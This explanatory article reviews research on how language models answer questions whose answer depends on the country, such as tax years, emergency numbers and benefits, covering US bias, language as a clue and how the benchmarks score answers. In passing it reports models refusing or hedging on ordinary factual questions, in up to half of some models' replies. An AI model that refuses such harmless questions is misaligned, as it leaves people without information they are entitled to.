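# How AI models handle questions whose answer depends on the country

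## What makes a correct answer depend on the country?

Laws, public bodies and the meanings of words differ between countries, so the correct answer to many factual questions depends on the country. People often ask such questions without naming one. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, will usually answer anyway, and its answer will be right for some countries and wrong for others.

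The answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. In South Africa it ends on 28 February, according to the country's revenue service, SARS. In the United Kingdom it ends on 5 April. In Australia it ends on 30 June, according to *Tax time*, a guide to filing a return on the government site myGov. In the United States the most common tax year is the calendar year, which ends on 31 December, according to *Publication 538, Accounting Periods and Methods* (2022), a guide from the federal tax agency, the IRS.

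Someone who asks an accountant in Sydney this question doesn't need to add "in Australia", because people leave out what seems obvious. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) connect this habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, and they built a set of test questions, LocQA, around it. A chatbot and its user may not share a setting that makes the country obvious. A question's locale is the country or region whose facts, rules and usage apply to it. A model's default country is the one it answers for when a question names none. A wrong-country answer is wrong for the user's country but would be right for another.

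### How the meaning shifts

Acronyms are the clearest example. A South African asking about a tax return uses SARS to mean the South African Revenue Service, while most other people use it to mean a respiratory disease. CPS means the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales and child protective services in the United States.

A name written out in full can mislead in the same way. Inland Revenue is New Zealand's tax department, but an older British reader will think of the body that HM Revenue and Customs replaced in 2005. "Parliament" means a different assembly in every country that has one, and LocQA includes a question about how many seats parliament has. For the Hebrew version, Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the general word for a parliament and avoid "Knesset", which would have identified the country as Israel.

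Legal terms are harder, because a term may keep its general meaning while its effect changes. In New Zealand the tax year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and a taxpayer who wants a different closing date has to apply for one. According to the IRS, a taxpayer in the United States adopts a tax year by filing a first return, and some may choose a twelve-month period that ends in a month other than December. So the American answer to the opening question strictly depends on the taxpayer. "Legal drinking age" means much the same thing everywhere, but a twenty-year-old is below it in the United States and Indonesia and above it in most other English-speaking countries. In Canada the age varies by province, so the jurisdiction, meaning the territory whose law applies, may be smaller than a country.

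Some things exist in only one country. Individuals in South Africa declare their income to SARS on a form called the ITR12. Workers in Australia get a Tax File Number from the Australian Taxation Office, as Study Australia's *Tax and superannuation* explains. Such terms cause little trouble when the user writes them, because they indicate the country. Problems arise when a question assumes something that the user's country lacks. "Who was the first president?" has no answer in a country that never had a president, so LocQA records "N/A" as the correct response there, and a model that replies "George Washington" is wrong.

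### A definition and an early count

The standard notation comes from *SITUATED QA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a study of questions whose answers change with the time or place of asking. A question *q* has an answer *a* when someone asks it in a context *c*. Each context has a type, temporal or geographical, and a value, such as a date or a place name. The question depends on geographical context if at least two places, c₁ and c₂, have different answers, so that a₁ ≠ a₂. The tax-year question meets this condition because its answers for South Africa and Australia differ.

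A question is locale-dependent if it passes this test across countries and does not name a country. "When does the Australian tax year end?" is about a local fact, but it is not locale-dependent because it names Australia.

A question meets the definition if at least two places have different answers, even if other places share the same one. Indonesia and the United States, for example, both have a drinking age of 21. Mor-Lan and colleagues call such a coincidence a collision. Collisions matter for scoring because a model that answers "21" to a question in Indonesian may have used either the Indonesian rule or the American one, and a scorer can't tell which from the answer alone.

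It is also not always clear whether a question is about a place. Zhang and Choi's annotators disagreed over "when were electric trains introduced", which can be about the world or the asker's own country. Their agreement on geographical dependence was moderate, at 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, made the same judgement nearly as well as people did. It matched the annotators' labels on 80.7% of the geographical test questions, while a new group of people matched them on 84% of a small sample.

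Zhang and Choi estimated that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, had answers that depended on time or place. About 4.4% of the questions named a place on which the answer depended.

Neither number counts the questions that leave the place out, and the collection could not supply that count. People who label questions for such datasets often reject the place-dependent ones as ambiguous because they cannot agree on which country the asker had in mind, so many of these questions were already gone when Zhang and Choi began. To make up the shortage, Zhang and Choi took questions that named a place and either deleted the place or replaced it with "we", which produced "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" (first for Tokyo, third for Shanghai). Between 37% and 46% of these altered questions depended on place, but those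 percentages do not show how often people ask such questions. The 16.5% comes from older English search queries, and the share in conversations with chatbots may be quite different.

### Lacking a fact and picking the wrong one

Suppose a user in Spain asks for the emergency number and a model answers 911. That number is right for the United States and Mexico, but Spain's is 112. The user then asks again, naming Spain. If the model now answers 112, the first mistake was a selection error, meaning the model could give the right number but gave another country's when the question didn't name one. If it still answers incorrectly, it has a knowledge gap.

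*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a selection error, in which a model has learned the correct answer for a country but gives a different one. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there.

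Zhang and Choi's older results show both errors. They tested one system that searched Wikipedia before answering and one that relied only on what it had learned in training. Each system answered the questions first without the place and then with a phrase such as "in Tokyo" added.

| Share of answers correct | Wikipedia search | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Place left out, right for the intended place | 6.1% | 7.1% |
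| Place left out, right for any recorded place | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| Place added, all places | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| Place added, common places | 27.5% | 19.2% |
| Place added, rare places | 22.1% | 9.2% |

The scores are low partly because answers had to match the expected wording exactly; the researchers themselves scored only 34% on a sample. The differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. When the question didn't name the place, nearly three in four of the answers that were correct for some place were correct for the wrong one. Naming the place quadrupled the accuracy of the system that used search and doubled that of the system that didn't. But the system without search was still only half as accurate on rare places as on common ones, and naming the place could not supply a fact that the system lacked. Search narrowed that gap considerably.

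Identifying the country can fix a selection error, in which the model answers for the wrong country. The user can state the country, or the system can ask for it or infer it from other evidence. Without the country, a model may answer 911 to a user in Spain even if it has learned the Spanish emergency number. The user's location doesn't help if the model never learned the fact. Filling that knowledge gap takes more training text about the country or a reliable local source at the time of the question.

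Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The answer a benchmark counts as correct is called the gold answer. For a locale-dependent question, a gold answer makes sense only for a specified country, so LocQA's 44 questions, translated into 12 languages, have 2,156 gold answers for 49 locales. A benchmark with a single gold answer to "When does the tax year end?" scores every response by one country's rules.

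*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests knowledge and selection separately. Its benchmark, LocalNewsQA, tests knowledge with 17,000 questions that each name one of 17 countries. It tests selection with another 1,700 questions that leave the country out and supply it in the surrounding context. Each of these 1,700 is paired with a second country that has a different correct answer, to check whether a model changes its answer when only the country changes. This check, called paired switching, reveals failures that ordinary accuracy can hide. For example, a model that always says the school year starts in September is right about the United States and wrong about Australia, so it scores 50% accuracy on the pair even though it ignores the country.

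Veselovsky and colleagues measure selection differently. They take a model's score on English questions that state the country and subtract its score on the same questions in a local language with no country stated. This comparison is closer to what users do, but it changes both the language and whether the country is stated, so part of the difference could come from weaker performance in the local language. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by asking every question in English.

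A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant that follows requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested several models before and after instruction tuning, because a change in the default country would point to this tuning as the cause.

### Clues to the country

A place stated in the question is the best clue, and the only one that the user controls fully. The wording can also help. "Colour" makes the United States less likely but leaves Britain, Australia, New Zealand and more. A currency narrows the possibilities about as much, since many countries have a dollar and several have a peso. More distinctive words can narrow them further. Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word in front of their questions, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency. This sharply reduced the difference between stating the country and leaving it out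 in every model and language they tried. But their questions offered only two options, typically one American and one local. A word that leads a model to choose the local option over the American one may not be enough for it to distinguish Bolivia from Peru.

Other clues come from the product around the model. ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the device's network address, and may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a search, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default. OpenAI describes using this information for local results such as restaurants, news and weather, which is a narrower task than working out which country's tax law a question is about. Gemini by default uses the general area of the network address, or the home and work addresses in the user's account, according to Google's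 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. DuckDuckGo gives the models behind its Duck.ai service the user's city only if the user allows it. Otherwise, they get only the date and the user's time zone and preferred units, and the time zone and units can rule out many countries but not identify one.

All of these clues can fail. A VPN, which routes traffic through another network, can make a user appear to be in the wrong country, and a saved address may be out of date. Even a correct location can mislead, since a person in Madrid may be asking about a flat in London. Benchmarks usually remove such clues. In their main test, Mor-Lan and colleagues gave the models only the question, so their results apply to models without the location data that a finished product might add.

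When a question has no other clue to the country, its language is still available, though Veselovsky and colleagues call language a noisy proxy for culture. A question in Japanese narrows down the possible countries far more than one in French. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is official, and the French Foreign Ministry's *International Francophonie Day 2026* (2026) gives 32 "States and governments", which may not be the same as a count of countries. Haiti, Mali and Switzerland share French but very little of their law. LocQA lists 20 locales for Spanish, and at least two of them have different emergency numbers.

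Language is also an unreliable sign of which country's rules apply to people who have moved. A Brazilian student in Melbourne may ask about tax in Portuguese, but after more than six months of study, the rules for Australian residents apply. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that models not infer a user's institutions directly from the language of the question, and that on subjects such as tax, labour and immigration they ask for the location when it is missing. It acknowledges that frequent requests for location are a burden, particularly for newcomers and international students who do not yet know the local terms.

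## Which country do models assume when a question names none?

When 32 language models answered LocQA's questions in languages other than English, half of their replies contained the answer for the United States. Some of these matches were coincidental, because countries often share an answer. Among the replies where the American answer differed from the local one, the most common kind gave both. The models lean towards the United States, but far fewer than half of their replies gave an American answer instead of the correct local one.

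### The questions and the grading

Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, started from about a dozen example questions. They wanted questions that translate well and have definite answers that seldom change. Sixteen bilingual annotators helped expand the list, translated it and looked up the answer for each country. A second annotator checked every translation and answer. The instructions ruled out phrases such as "your country", which would imply a particular place or that a human was answering.

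The 44 questions cover topics such as the emergency number, the retirement age, the shape of a stop sign and the length of parental leave. They exist in English, Spanish, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese. For each language, the researchers looked for countries with at least a million native speakers, which resulted in 49 locales, each pairing a language with a country. Canada appears under both English and French, Switzerland under French and German, and the United States under English and Spanish, so the set includes 46 countries.

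Spanish has 20 locales, while English has seven: Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The English set does not include India, Nigeria or the Philippines, which all have large numbers of English speakers, most of whom grew up with another language.

Each model received only the question, once in each language, and replied in its own words. Open replies show which country's facts a model produces when it has no multiple-choice options to pick from. The 32 models include OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and 4, and downloadable models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. Mor-Lan and colleagues presented the study at a conference in July 2026, but these models came out in 2024 and 2025.

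Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the replies. It first identified which local answers mean the same as the American one, so that "1 de enero" and "January 1st" would match. It then listed which of the gold answers for that language's countries and the United States each reply gave as correct. It did not count answers mentioned only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US".

The researchers checked 80 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. They also repeated the grading with GPT-5-mini, and the two graders' scores for US bias correlated at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence that the graders rank the models alike, but weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because the correlation would be just as high if one grader found more American answers in every model.

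### Global bias and regional bias

LocQA's first measure, global bias, captures how far a model's replies favour the American answer. For each language other than English, it is

global bias = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions whose reply includes the American answer. The expected share is the fraction of the language's countries whose gold answer matches the American one, averaged over all the questions. A model would reach this share, on average, if it gave one answer per question, each time for a randomly chosen country that speaks the language. The final score is the average over the 11 languages, which keeps Spanish from dominating.

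Here is the calculation for four questions in Italian, with invented replies. LocQA has only one locale for Italian, which is Italy.

| Question | Answer for Italy | Answer for the US | Model's reply | American answer in reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National currency | Euro | Dollar | The euro | No |
| Legal drinking age | 18 | 21 | 18 | No |
| Emergency number | 112 | 911 | 112 in Italy, 911 in the United States | Yes |
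| Days of the weekend | Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday | Yes |

The weekend is a coincidental match, so the expected share is one in four (0.25). The American answer appears in two of the four replies, so the observed share is 0.50. Global bias is therefore 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. If Italian had a second country with a different weekend, the weekend question would count for only half, and the expected share would fall to 0.125.

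All four replies are correct for Italy. If the model had replied only "911" to the third question, an Italian would have been given the wrong emergency number, and the score would still have been 0.25.

Regional bias, the second measure, compares countries that share a language. A country's score is its share of the matches between replies and gold answers, divided by the share expected from the gold answers alone. A score above 1 means the replies match that country's answers more often than expected.

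A model might be asked two questions in Portuguese, one about the currency and one about the weekend. Brazil and Portugal have different currencies but the same weekend. In LocQA's count of gold answers, an answer that two countries share adds two to each country's total, so Brazil and Portugal each have a total of three and an expected share of one half. If the model replies "the real" and "Saturday and Sunday", Brazil matches twice and Portugal once, so their observed shares are two thirds and one third. Dividing observed share by expected share gives Brazil a score of 1.33 and Portugal 0.67. The researchers summarise a model by averaging the scores' distances from 1, which gives 0.33 here.

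If the model instead replies "the real in Brazil and the euro in Portugal", both countries score 1 and regional bias disappears. If it adds "and the dollar in the United States", regional bias stays at zero but global bias rises. Longer lists tend to lower regional bias and raise global bias, which matters for much of what LocQA found.

### How often the American answer appears

On average across all the models, 50% of replies gave the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, for a global bias of 0.24. Models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a downloadable model, to 0.42 for Grok 4. Each score comes from 484 replies, one for each of the 44 questions in 11 languages, so small differences between models mean little.

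A model can also get a low global bias score by giving few definite answers. In 18.2% of replies, the grader found neither a local answer nor the American one, often because the model refused or hedged. This share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Such replies lower the score without being any more useful to people outside the United States. When the researchers excluded them, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.81, so the order stayed broadly the same, though some models changed places. Veselovsky and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o, which declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities when they gave no cultural context.

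The subject of the question made a large difference. For questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the emergency number, 41% of replies gave the American answer, where coincidence predicted 10%. For questions under the heading of law, the figures were 59% and 54%, the smallest excess of any subject. This small excess is a poor guide to how well the models handle law. The heading covers jaywalking fines, pepper spray and paid holiday, and the first two call for a yes or a no, so many countries are bound to share the American answer. The drinking age and parental leave are also set by law, but they fall under state and country.

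Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies containing American answers or comparisons into five types. The last percentage in this table is the 50% minus the other four.

| What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the local answer and adds the American one | Telephone code, in Korean: +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, +81 for Japan | 17.5% |
| Prefers the American answer where the language has several valid ones | Emergency number, in Spanish: 911 | 8.7% |
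| Gives the American answer instead of a local one | Signing of the constitution, in French: 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Verb forms, in Spanish: a comparison with English | 1.4% |
| Gives a local answer that the US happens to share | Drinking age, in Indonesian: 21 | About 16% |

The study calls the first type intrusion and treats it as bias because the American answer is unnecessary in a reply to a question in Korean. Its own example makes that hard to accept. When asked "What is my international phone code?", the model began with "It depends on your location" and then listed the codes. That is a good reply from a system that doesn't know where the user is, since a bare "+82" would be wrong for a Korean speaker in Los Angeles. But because the list includes +1, the study counts the reply toward the model's global bias.

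The Japanese code in the same reply had no effect on the score, because the grader's list of possible answers to a question in Korean covered only North Korea, South Korea and the United States. LocQA shows that models often add American answers, but not that they add them more often than Japanese, British or Chinese ones. The claim that the United States is the models' usual point of reference depends on that comparison.

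Full replacement, called erasure in the study, accounts for about one reply in 15. Another 8.7% of replies favour the American answer among several valid ones. The total, about 15%, is a better estimate than 50% of the share of replies that could mislead someone by favouring the United States. It is still not an error rate, because the American answer can be correct elsewhere, as "911" is for a Spanish speaker in Mexico. Global bias also doesn't count wrong-country answers unrelated to the United States, such as Spain's retirement age given to a Bolivian user.

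Companies often insert the user's location into the prompt, as Col and Chan (2026) point out in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, so a finished product may produce a different mix of replies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, which tested English and Chinese, found that the standing instructions a company puts before a conversation also affect replies, mainly by shifting them from general or comparative answers to answers for one jurisdiction. The question's language still influenced replies when these instructions were present.

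### Which countries lose out

The global bias score excludes English, so the evidence on English-speaking countries comes from the regional bias score. The United States scored above 1, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below 1. An Australian who asks about the retirement age in English faces the same problem as a Bolivian who asks in Spanish, because answers for a few other countries displace the local one.

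In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese each have only one locale in LocQA, so there were no countries to compare within those languages.

Mor-Lan and colleagues then plotted each country's score, averaged over the models, against the number of people there who speak the language. A straight line explained 14% of the variation between countries, while a curve based on the logarithm of that number explained 41%. On that curve, a country with ten times as many speakers as another, such as 50 million rather than 5 million, typically scores 0.19 higher. The effect of size therefore flattens out, and Brazil's lead over its neighbours in the ranking is much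 smaller than its population alone would suggest.

This fit does not justify the study's description of models as "demographic probability engines." More than half of the variation remains unexplained, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored low although more people live there than in France (many of them do not speak French). Populous countries also tend to produce more news, official documents and websites, so the number of speakers may only be a proxy for the amount of text from each country. LocQA cannot rule this out because it has no information about the text the models trained on.

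Regional differences were largest where global bias was small. On leisure and culture, which includes the retirement age and the average number of children per family, countries' scores differed from 1 by an average of 0.69, while American answers appeared only 7 percentage points more often than expected by coincidence. A model can therefore avoid the American answer and still give most of a language's speakers facts about a country other than their own.

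### What changes with instruction tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen downloadable base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see whether tuning affects the country a model assumes. A base model might not answer a question, so every prompt in this comparison began with three solved examples: the sum of 2 and 2, the largest ocean, and the planet closest to the Sun. The examples showed the format without hinting at a country.

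Tuning raised global bias in every model family, while regional bias generally fell. Larger models had more global bias than smaller ones, before and after tuning. The researchers call the rise in global bias a "cultural alignment tax", meaning that a model loses local accuracy as it becomes a better assistant.

They trace both the rise in global bias and the fall in regional bias to the number of answers in a reply. Tuned models gave more valid answers per question than base models, even though each of the three examples had shown a single short answer. Across the pairs of models, the increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in global bias, but only 0.47 with the fall in regional bias. With so few models, a correlation as large as 0.47 would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

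The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence that tuning makes models more American than it appears, because much of it follows from how the score works. The observed share counts any reply that includes the American answer, however many others it lists, while the expected share assumes one answer per reply. The United States is one of the 20 locales for Spanish, so a model that correctly listed every country's answer to every question would always include the American one and would have the highest global bias possible for Spanish.

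When a user asks for the emergency number in Spanish, a base model that replies "911" has in effect assumed a country. A tuned model that replies "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico and the United States" avoids that assumption and gives a user in Madrid the right number. On this question, the two replies contribute equally to global bias. The comparison shows that tuned models list more answers, often including American ones, but not that tuning makes a model more likely to treat the user as American.

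Mor-Lan and colleagues accept part of this, since they conclude that tuning makes models replace local answers less often. They still worry that models choose the United States as the extra example so regularly that it becomes the standard against which other countries are seen. This concern about emphasis is reasonable, since someone who reads the American answer first may well stop there. To test it, a grader would have to record the order of the answers and which other foreign countries appear.

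### When the question names the country

In a separate test, Mor-Lan and colleagues stated the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Answering with the American dollar here could not be due to ambiguity about the country. More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.49 over all the models and 0.64 among those with an accuracy above 70%.

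Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that larger and more capable models will become fairer to other countries on their own. But the American share of errors can rise while the number of errors falls. Suppose one model makes 40 errors in 100 questions, 4 of them American, and a better model makes 10 errors, 3 of them American. The American share rises from 10% to 30%, even though the better model makes fewer American errors and far fewer errors overall.

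The interpretation of these errors is also open to dispute. The researchers argue that American answers are more than a random fallback for missing knowledge, because they make up a larger share of errors in the most accurate models. But they may still be a non-random fallback. A model that lacks the Bolivian answer to a question will probably guess something common in its training text, which the American answer often is. If so, the underlying problem is a knowledge gap.

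Veselovsky and colleagues provide clearer evidence of selection errors. In most of the models they studied, they found gaps of more than 10% between questions that named the country and questions that did not, although the questions also differed in language. Together with LocQA, this supports the limited conclusion that models can often give a local fact but don't unless the user names the country, and that even then some of their remaining errors are answers for the United States.

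### Results on newer models

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 in a different way, using 3,077 requests for information that people had made to chatbots, all in English. It evaluated replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without web search, and from the older Llama 3.3 without it. The first three are newer than the models from the same companies in LocQA, though they too had successors by the end of 2026.

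When a request gave no sign of a country, a reply failed the test for US bias if it presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly labelled the information as American or told the user to check local rules. Saying "It depends on your location" therefore helps a model on this test, whereas in LocQA the list that follows that statement can count against the model.

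| Share of replies that failed | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, no search | 4.9% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Factual questions, with search | 8.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | – |
| Questions needing judgement, no search | 3.0% | 13.4% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Questions needing judgement, with search | 10.2% | 9.5% | 20.6% | – |

The newer models still default to the United States, and comparing these percentages with LocQA's 50% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Every LocQA question was chosen for its link to a country or a language, while Ceron and colleagues used whatever people had asked. Some of those questions, such as which foods are high in protein, give a model little reason to mention American law. The failure rate among locale-dependent questions alone would be higher. A failure also isn't necessarily a wrong answer,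 because some of the people asking were presumably American.

Gemini failed less often on both kinds of question when it could search the web, which might turn up local sources. GPT-5.4 and Claude failed more often with search, and Claude's failure rate roughly doubled. Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced failures, so their test could not establish whether these increases were more than chance. Gemini's reduction was the only one large enough to rule out chance.

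The individual percentages are also less certain than they look, because people found this kind of bias hard to label. Agreement between two annotators was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, which is interpreted the same way as Fleiss' kappa. After discussion it rose to 0.40, still much lower than on the study's other criteria. GPT-5.4-mini, which graded the full set, matched the final human label in 83% of the 31 cases used to check it.

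Two replies that the study counted as US bias differ in how useful they are to someone outside the US. When someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, the reply named the IRS, other American agencies and the federal jobs website, which is of no use to a person in Dublin. When another person asked for the easiest way to make money, the reply suggested selling things on Craigslist and delivering food for DoorDash. Someone in Dublin could follow that advice using a different website and app.

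## Does the language of a question tell a model which country is meant?

When a question names no country, its language strongly influences which country's rules a model uses, but it is a poor guide to where the user lives. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 65 languages in a set of Australian conversations, about 39% of which were not in English. In *The News Says, the Bot Says* (2025), immigrants read local news with the help of a chatbot, and one asked it in Vietnamese whether a new rental law was better for homeowners or renters.

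To answer that question, a model has to identify the right country and then recall facts about it in Vietnamese, and the language can interfere with both steps.

### The same prompts in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh of Brown University tested how a prompt's language affects which country a chatbot answers about. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Mandarin Chinese. None named a country.

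Seven models answered the prompts, four from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt three times: once with no system prompt (standing instructions from the researchers), once with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 replies.

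A bilingual annotator read each reply, without seeing which model wrote it, and recorded which country's rules it used. A reply that mentioned the IRS, for example, counted as American even if it never named the United States. The table combines the results for all seven models.

| Language and instruction | US rules | China's rules | Another jurisdiction's rules | Several jurisdictions | Generic |
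|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, be helpful | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| English, one answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, none | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, be helpful | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Chinese, one answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Under the first two conditions, more than 70% of the English replies either compared several places or stayed generic. About half of the Chinese replies used China's rules, and almost none used American ones. The default country therefore changes with the language, and the American lean that LocQA found describes only part of how models behave.

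Telling models to give one answer had very different effects in the two languages. In English, it raised the share of replies that used American rules from about a quarter to 74.5%. The higher figure therefore measures how often models choose the United States when pressed to choose. In Chinese, the share that used China's rules barely changed overall, and among the three Chinese models it fell from 62% to 46% as more replies became generic.

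The difference between the languages had the same direction in all seven models and under all three conditions. Every model used China's rules more often in Chinese than in English, and American rules more often in English than in Chinese. This agreement matters because the 2,520 replies come from only seven models and 60 topics, so one or two extreme models could have produced a large average difference. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, all seven would lean in the expected direction less than 1% of the time. (That figure treats the models as independent, which they are not entirely, since they probably learned from much of the same web text.)

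The agreement is also evidence that models don't simply favour their makers' home country. GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English replies but none of its Chinese ones, and Qwen3-8B used China's rules in 38% of its Chinese replies but none of its English ones.

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, but smaller clues remained. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One Chinese prompt also contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the mainland's legal term for the review of an official decision. Someone in Taipei would have typed the prompts differently, and Wang and Suresh did not test whether the models would have answered for Taiwan if they had been given that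 wording.

The prompts are also noun phrases, closer to encyclopedia headings than to what someone who has just lost a job would type. A real question may contain more clues, and in a real conversation the model can ask for the location. One person labelled all the replies, although a second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78). The labels record which country's rules a reply used, but not whether it stated them correctly or whether a user would have acted on them, so the study did not measure harm.

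Some evidence suggests that longer questions follow the same pattern. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice, modelled on real chatbot conversations, and put them to five smaller models in six languages. They then translated the replies into English and asked another model to identify the culture behind each one. It matched most replies to the culture associated with the original language. However, it had to choose between English/Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American and Jewish, with no neutral option, even when the advice would suit anyone.

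### A Chinese speaker in Germany

Suppose someone who has moved from Chengdu to Berlin loses their job and asks a chatbot, in Chinese, about unemployment insurance and whom it covers. In Germany, the employment agency (Agentur für Arbeit) pays the benefit. According to Willkommenszentrum Berlin's *Unemployment benefits*, a guide for newcomers, a claimant must register as unemployed with the agency in time and have worked in an insured job for at least 12 of the last 30 months. Someone under 50 can receive the benefit for up to a year.

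In China, local social insurance agencies pay unemployment benefits, according to a 2018 profile on the website of the China Social Security Research Center (中国社会保障研究中心). A reply based on China's rules would send the person to an office that does not exist in Berlin, and looking for it could take time the person needs to register.

A newcomer to Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may get an answer based on China's rules. Wang and Suresh's 60 prompts included "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Across all topics, 214 of the 420 Chinese replies without a system prompt used China's rules, and only one used the rules of a jurisdiction other than China or the United States. Another 52 compared several jurisdictions, and some of those may have included Germany. Asking in English would probably not help much, since only 5 of the 420 English replies used the rules of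 a jurisdiction other than those two. Asking in German would give a stronger clue, but the model could still take the question to be about Austria or Switzerland, and a newcomer may not write German well.

Even if a user mentions Berlin earlier in the conversation, a model may not answer for Germany. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations that contained clues to a user's country, such as the name of a French shop or the format of a phone number. They asked models to identify the country and, separately, to answer a question about a picture, using units that suited the user, such as degrees Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American.

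The best model from each company named the right country about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, so a model could identify a user as French and still answer in units that French people don't use. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the stronger models closed most of this gap.

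In the same experiment, when models with no clues guessed a country, their most common guess was the United States, yet they answered mainly in metric units. A model may therefore have no single default country, assuming one when someone asks where the user is from and following another's conventions in its answers.

### Naming the country or relying on the language

The person in Berlin can avoid most of this by writing "in Germany" in the question. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much a user loses by relying on the language instead. Their "explicit–implicit localization gap" is the difference in results between asking in English with the country stated and asking in the local language without it. They tested versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali.

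The largest gap was 68 percentage points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though Aya's developers built it for multilingual use. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion version. For Llama 3.1, it was 20 points for the 70B version and 37 for the 8B version.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the questions. These are the shares of local answers from Gemma 2 9B. Guessing between the two options would give 50%.

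| Questions about | Language only | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6% | 100% |
| The user's name | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| Customs, from the CulturalBench test | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The city questions ask where the user most likely lives, with options such as Chicago and Istanbul, so a user who has said "I live in Turkey" has almost given the answer. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of local customs, the gap was 11 points. That is probably a better guide to what happens with ordinary factual questions.

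A gap appeared for the United States too. Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only 60% of the time when the question was in English and named no country, compared with 90% when the user claimed to live in the United States. A default to American answers can't explain this gap, and the model often seems to have been close to guessing when no country was stated.

Veselovsky and colleagues also examined the internal states of Gemma 2 9B to see how the language of a question affects the answer. They ran the model on a Russian question, copied its internal state at one layer of the network, and inserted that state into a run on the English version. They repeated this at each layer to find where the answer changed from an American name to a Russian one. They did the same with questions that stated the country. The language and the stated country both took effect between layers 23 and 30, but the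 language had a weaker effect.

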